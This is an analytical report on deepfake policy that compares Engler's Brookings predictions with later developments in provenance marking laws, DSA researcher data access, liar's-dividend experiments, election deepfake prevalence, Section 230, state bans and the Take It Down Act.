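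California's AI Transparency Act goes further, because it also covers platforms and cameras. An analysis for the California Legislature sums up the plan: generators disclose that their output is "fake", recording devices disclose that theirs is "real", and platforms show this information to users. The duties for generators took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state changed them less than two months later. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the amendment, SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September:

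- The law now covers any generator available to the public in California. Before, it covered only those with more than a million monthly users.
- Hidden marks remain compulsory where technically feasible. They must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and must now also indicate whether the system created the content or altered it. Minor changes such as cropping or resizing don't count.
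- Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.
- Providers must still offer a free checking tool, which the law now calls a "disclosure verification tool" instead of an "AI detection tool".

The new name is more accurate because such a tool can confirm that a video carries a provider's mark but can't show that an unmarked video is real. Dropping the visible label makes viewers more dependent on platforms to read the hidden marks.

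From 1 January 2027, under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies content as AI-made or camera-recorded, and let them inspect it. The platform must not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. This would close one of the largest gaps in the refinery example. But the duty covers only data that complies with, or is interoperable with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. A platform might have to preserve a Content Credential but be allowed to ignore a watermark that only one company can read.

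California's rules reach camera makers last. From 1 January 2028, these companies must let users include provenance data by default in what they record, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The state can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, but private citizens can't sue.

Models that people download and modify are harder to regulate. From 2027, sites that host generators may not knowingly offer any that fail to add hidden marks. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking must act within 72 hours, but it has no duty to monitor licensees. Someone who removes the marking code privately will probably escape notice. Engler raised a similar doubt in Brookings' *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, writing that watermarks for generated text might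 not adapt well to many models that users can modify. Companies are going ahead with marking text anyway. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its model Claude.

### Does his doubt about coverage still hold?

Many genuine recordings will still lack provenance data. The EU's marking requirement applies to AI output, California's requirement for camera makers is still a year away, and older phones and cameras will stay in use long after that. If signing real footage remains optional, as Gregory thinks it should, some people will always have no signature to show that their video is authentic.

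Provenance marking already covers more AI-made content than Engler's doubt about registration would suggest. His 2019 paper didn't consider marking the fakes themselves. Registration requires every creator to take part, whereas a generator can add a watermark automatically, even without the user's knowledge. That should help with the careless amateurs he expected to make many of the fakes, but it will do much less against an influence campaign that runs its own unmarked model. When a fake reuses published footage, a reverse search could find the original, so Deshmukh and colleagues go too far in calling detectors the only recourse for unmarked content. They are nearly right about unmarked clips generated entirely from text, because there is no original to find. The remaining options are then a detector or ordinary reporting, such as finding someone who was there.

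## Platform data, platform liability and deepfake bans

Detectors, reverse searches and watermarks deal with one clip at a time. Engler also wanted to know how fakes spread and which measures slow them down. Finding out requires records that belong to the platforms.

### Why outside researchers needed the data

Engler's example in the 2019 Brookings paper was WhatsApp. To slow the spread of misinformation, the company ran a trial and then cut the number of recipients for a message from 256 to five. Independent researchers found that this only partly worked, and that false content could still travel quickly and widely through the app's groups. But WhatsApp didn't share its data, so nobody outside the company could check the results of its trial, and the researchers had to gather messages laboriously and got only some of what they needed.

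In 2019, Engler recommended encouraging companies to share data in ways that protect privacy. There was some precedent for this. Twitter had released millions of tweets from state propaganda campaigns, and Facebook was preparing to release election data through Social Science One, a partnership with academics, though the release was running late.

By 2021 Engler no longer thought it was enough to encourage platforms to share data. Social Science One had failed to give researchers sufficiently complete data, and its whole European advisory committee had resigned. In *Platform data access is a lynchpin of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, published by Brookings, he wrote that voluntary measures were "simply not working". He supported a rule in the draft Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, that would compel the largest platforms to give data to approved researchers.

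He called this rule a lynchpin because the draft's other checks depended on the companies. Platforms would assess their own risks and choose and pay their own auditors, giving the auditors a financial reason to be agreeable. Platforms and auditors would probably be more honest if an academic with the same data could publicly contradict them. Researchers could also test claims such as YouTube's 2019 statement that changes to its algorithm had led people to watch fewer fringe videos.

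A later case supports Engler. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration between Meta and two dozen prominent researchers around the 2020 US election. An independent analysis found that the resulting research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it didn't reveal temporary changes to the algorithm during the study.

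Engler acknowledged that researchers would rarely be able to tell whether a platform had left something out, so he wanted the compulsory audits to check for omissions. He also doubted that most universities could protect such sensitive data from skilled hackers, and suggested secure central facilities like those that hold US census records.

### What Article 40 has delivered

The rule became Article 40 of the DSA. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and only to research on "systemic risks" there, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. For public data, such as politicians' posts, researchers apply directly to the platform. For non-public data, including records of what people saw in their feeds, the process is longer:

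1. The researcher applies through a European Commission portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base.
2. The regulator checks seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists. They include independence from commercial interests, adequate data security, and a request no broader than the research needs.
3. The regulator in the platform's country makes the final decision. For most large platforms this is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.
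4. If it approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes but can't simply refuse.

The second route could provide data that public posts don't. In 2021 Engler pointed out that outsiders could see which tweets people shared, but not which ones they saw and ignored. Without that data it's hard to say how many people a deepfake reached, let alone whether a label changed what they did.

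So far the second route has produced very little. The portal opened on 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes the experience of a team that applied for TikTok data that day. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process, but the Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of the seven conditions. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to notes in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS.

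Access to public data is better but uneven. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling report in *Open Sesame?* (2026) that TikTok's acceptance rate for applications rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rose from 33% to 61%. X has granted access less readily. According to Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a project that tracks applications found that TikTok had approved 11 of 13 and X had rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report these cases voluntarily, so the true rejection rate is probably higher.

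In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. The Commission found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting public data themselves, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. In July 2026 it accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026)). It has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok don't give researchers adequate access to public data, as DW reported.

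Meanwhile, researchers lost much of the data access that companies had offered voluntarily. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, according to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). In a 2024 survey cited in the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Access Denied* (2025), 51% of 222 researchers said they had avoided studying a large platform or search engine because they couldn't get its data.

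Engler was right that voluntary access would fail, but a legal right hasn't yet replaced it. Some of the delay is normal for a new procedure, but some may last because researchers must show their funding before they apply, while funders often want to know the data is available before they pay. The WhatsApp question would still be hard to answer. The draft he reviewed left out messaging apps, and WhatsApp now falls under the DSA because of its public channels, not the private messages and groups where the forwarding limit applied.

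### Testing the harms he expected

The liar's dividend has been the easiest of Engler's three harms to test by experiment. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false and either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

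When participants read about the scandal, the false denials raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In the first, 44% of the people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a denial.

When participants watched the scandal on video, calling it a deepfake mostly failed. Only one of four comparisons showed a clear gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the statement that blamed opponents. This counts somewhat against Engler's version of the liar's dividend, which was about recordings. But the clear gain came in the later experiment, in November 2022, while the earlier one, in February 2021, found no effect for video. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. That fits Chesney and Citron's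 suggestion that the dividend grows with awareness, although the later experiment also used a different survey company and took place just after an election. Both experiments ended before convincing AI video was widely available, so the result for video may be out of date.

Denials don't always succeed in practice either. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said damaging footage was AI-generated, but investigators showed it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares the public's reaction to his claim with its reaction to an actual deepfake, and concludes that the claim deceived relatively fewer people.

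Engler's main expectation, that many fakes would slowly cloud the internet, has less support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a WIRED database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. They found that half weren't deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Paris and Donovan had argued something similar in 2019. But a database of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and it doesn't show how many people saw the rest. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that there is too little data to conclude whether AI disrupted the 2024 elections.

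*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how widespread deepfakes are. Livernoche and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days around the vote and ran a detector on them. It flagged 5.9% of the images overall and 7.9% on X, but the flagged posts on X received only 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful deepfakes received 0.1%. Many of the flagged images were jokes, illustrations or unrelated to politics. Realistic fake news pictures were rarer but drew more views than most of the other political categories. The study concludes that the danger comes from a few credible fabrications, which is nearly the reverse of what Engler expected.

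These figures depend on a detector, and its errors matter most where fakes are rare. In a check against 1,220 images from the same platforms, it caught 77.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images. If those rates held across all the images, about 6.6% would be deepfakes, slightly more than the detector flagged. On Bluesky, where it flagged 2.2% of images, the true share would be about 1.8%, and more than a third of the flagged images would be real.

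The study also left out video, reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. Excluding reposts and small accounts could hide some of the bot activity that worried Engler. The researchers could collect posts from X only because they paid for a subscription.

Coverage of the 2026 US midterms was more alarmed, as the title of The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) suggests. The Canadian figures are a reason to be cautious about the word "inundated", because deepfakes can be common among the images people post and still make up a tiny part of what people see.

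### Sexual images and fraud

Engler's 2019 paper mentioned sexual deepfakes in one sentence and didn't discuss fraud, but both became major harms. Around the start of 2026, users of X used its chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images on a large scale. In 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues and transferred the money. Engler named both dangers in his 2023 essay on generative AI, which described how fraudsters had obtained $240,000 by cloning a chief executive's voice.

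Engler's three harms all concern what the public believes, but sexual deepfakes and fraud mostly cause harm in other ways. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. A fraudster only has to fool one person long enough to get a payment, and may never post anything on a platform. Research access to social media data would reveal little about this kind of fraud. A public search tool wouldn't help during a live call, and phoning the supposed colleague back on a known number would help more.

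### Section 230 and platform liability

If a user posts a defamatory deepfake in the United States, the victim can sue the user but usually not the platform. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a platform may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. The section also protects platforms when they remove material in good faith, so they can moderate without becoming liable for whatever they miss. It doesn't protect them from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

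Chesney and Citron argued that courts had stretched this immunity too far, protecting platforms "even when they solicit or knowingly host illegal or tortious activity". They favoured letting a platform keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps against unlawful uses of its service. Engler saw the practical benefit as leverage for victims. Anonymous forgers are hard to find and may live abroad, but a platform is easy to identify and can delete the video. The risk of a lawsuit would give it a reason to answer the victim's request.

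The free-speech objection is that platforms would have reason to delete whatever anyone complains about, because they earn almost nothing from any single post and one lawsuit can be expensive. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court gave much the same reason for refusing to make platforms liable for defamatory posts they had been told about. A politician could use such a rule to get a genuine recording removed. A "reasonable steps" test would weaken the incentive to delete, since a platform could make one wrong decision without losing its immunity, but a small company might still delete a video rather than argue in court about what is reasonable.

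Changing Section 230 would also do less about political deepfakes than Engler's discussion might suggest. Removing platforms' immunity doesn't make any content unlawful. A victim would still need a legal claim, such as defamation, and much of the satirical and misleading material Engler expected wouldn't support one.

The main exception Congress has added to Section 230 covers sex trafficking and dates from 2018. In December 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would repeal the section two years after enactment. For intimate images, Congress instead gave platforms a specific duty and left their general immunity in place.

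### Bans on election deepfakes

California's 2019 law prohibited people from maliciously distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election, if they meant to harm the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. It allowed fakes that carried a disclosure, so it was not a complete ban. Engler said it was not yet clear whether the law was enforceable, effective or legal.

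Other states followed. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counted twenty states with laws on election deepfakes by late 2024. Most of these laws required a label, while California, Minnesota and Texas had outright bans. In April 2026, The American Prospect found that most state laws still required only disclosure.

California went further in 2024 with two laws. The first extended the restricted period to 120 days before an election and also covered fakes about election officials and voting. The second required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and X also opposed the laws. A federal judge put most of the first law on hold within weeks. In August 2025 he ruled that the first law violated the First Amendment and that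 Section 230 overrode the second.

Engler asked whether such bans would be legal, and the trial court held that California's successor laws were not. The judge reasoned that a state restricting political speech has to show that nothing milder would work, and that false claims about politicians can usually be answered with more speech. The second ruling shows that Engler's two legal ideas depend on each other. While Section 230 stands, a state can't easily make platforms police election deepfakes, even if a court would accept how the state defines them.

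### Removing intimate images on request

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, avoids much of this difficulty. The Act criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, identifies the image and states in good faith that the person didn't consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Since that deadline, the Federal Trade Commission has been able to seek penalties from platforms that don't comply. The Act doesn't let victims sue platforms.

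None of this requires a deepfake detector. The Act covers authentic images as well as fakes, so the platform only has to decide whether the image is intimate, whether it shows the person making the request, and whether the request is valid. A more convincing deepfake doesn't make these decisions harder. Software can find identical copies by comparing the files' fingerprints.

Election deepfakes can't be handled this way, because whether a video should stay up depends on whether it is real. Voters should see a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe, but not a fake of the same scene. If platforms had to delete such videos whenever the candidate objected, a candidate could get a genuine recording removed by claiming it was fake, an example of the "liar's dividend."

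Someone could still use the Act to suppress lawful material, because it gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest a removal and its 48-hour deadline leaves little time to investigate. The Act also works only once the victim has found the published image. An altered copy may not count as identical to the original, so the victim could have to file repeated requests.

### Stopping a share of the abuse

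Engler's 2023 essay for Brookings looked at the companies that make generators rather than the platforms that spread the output. He wrote that these companies could address malicious use by filtering violent and sexual images out of training data, checking requests and outputs, suspending repeat offenders, and trying to recognise their own models' output later. He thought these measures might be moderately effective together, but that determined people would get round them. He compared the task to content moderation, "where even the best systems only prevent some proportion of banned content".

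This standard is less strict than the one he used in 2019, when he objected that a detector catching 90% of deepfakes would let too many through. The later standard seems better, because a filter that stops most casual users from making sexual images of their classmates prevents a lot of harm, even if a skilled forger can use another model.

The comparison also led him to prefer the DSA to the EU's AI Act. He thought the AI Act, then a draft, mainly covered AI in products and in decisions by companies and governments, whereas malicious use raises the question of what content to allow. He suggested amending the DSA, which also had more suitable enforcement powers. The EU ended up using both laws. The AI Act now contains the marking and labelling duties, and the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The DSA has no category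 for AI services, but the Commission avoided an amendment by classing ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The DSA's rules on assessing systemic risks and giving researchers data therefore apply to ChatGPT, but not to a generator that someone runs on their own computer.
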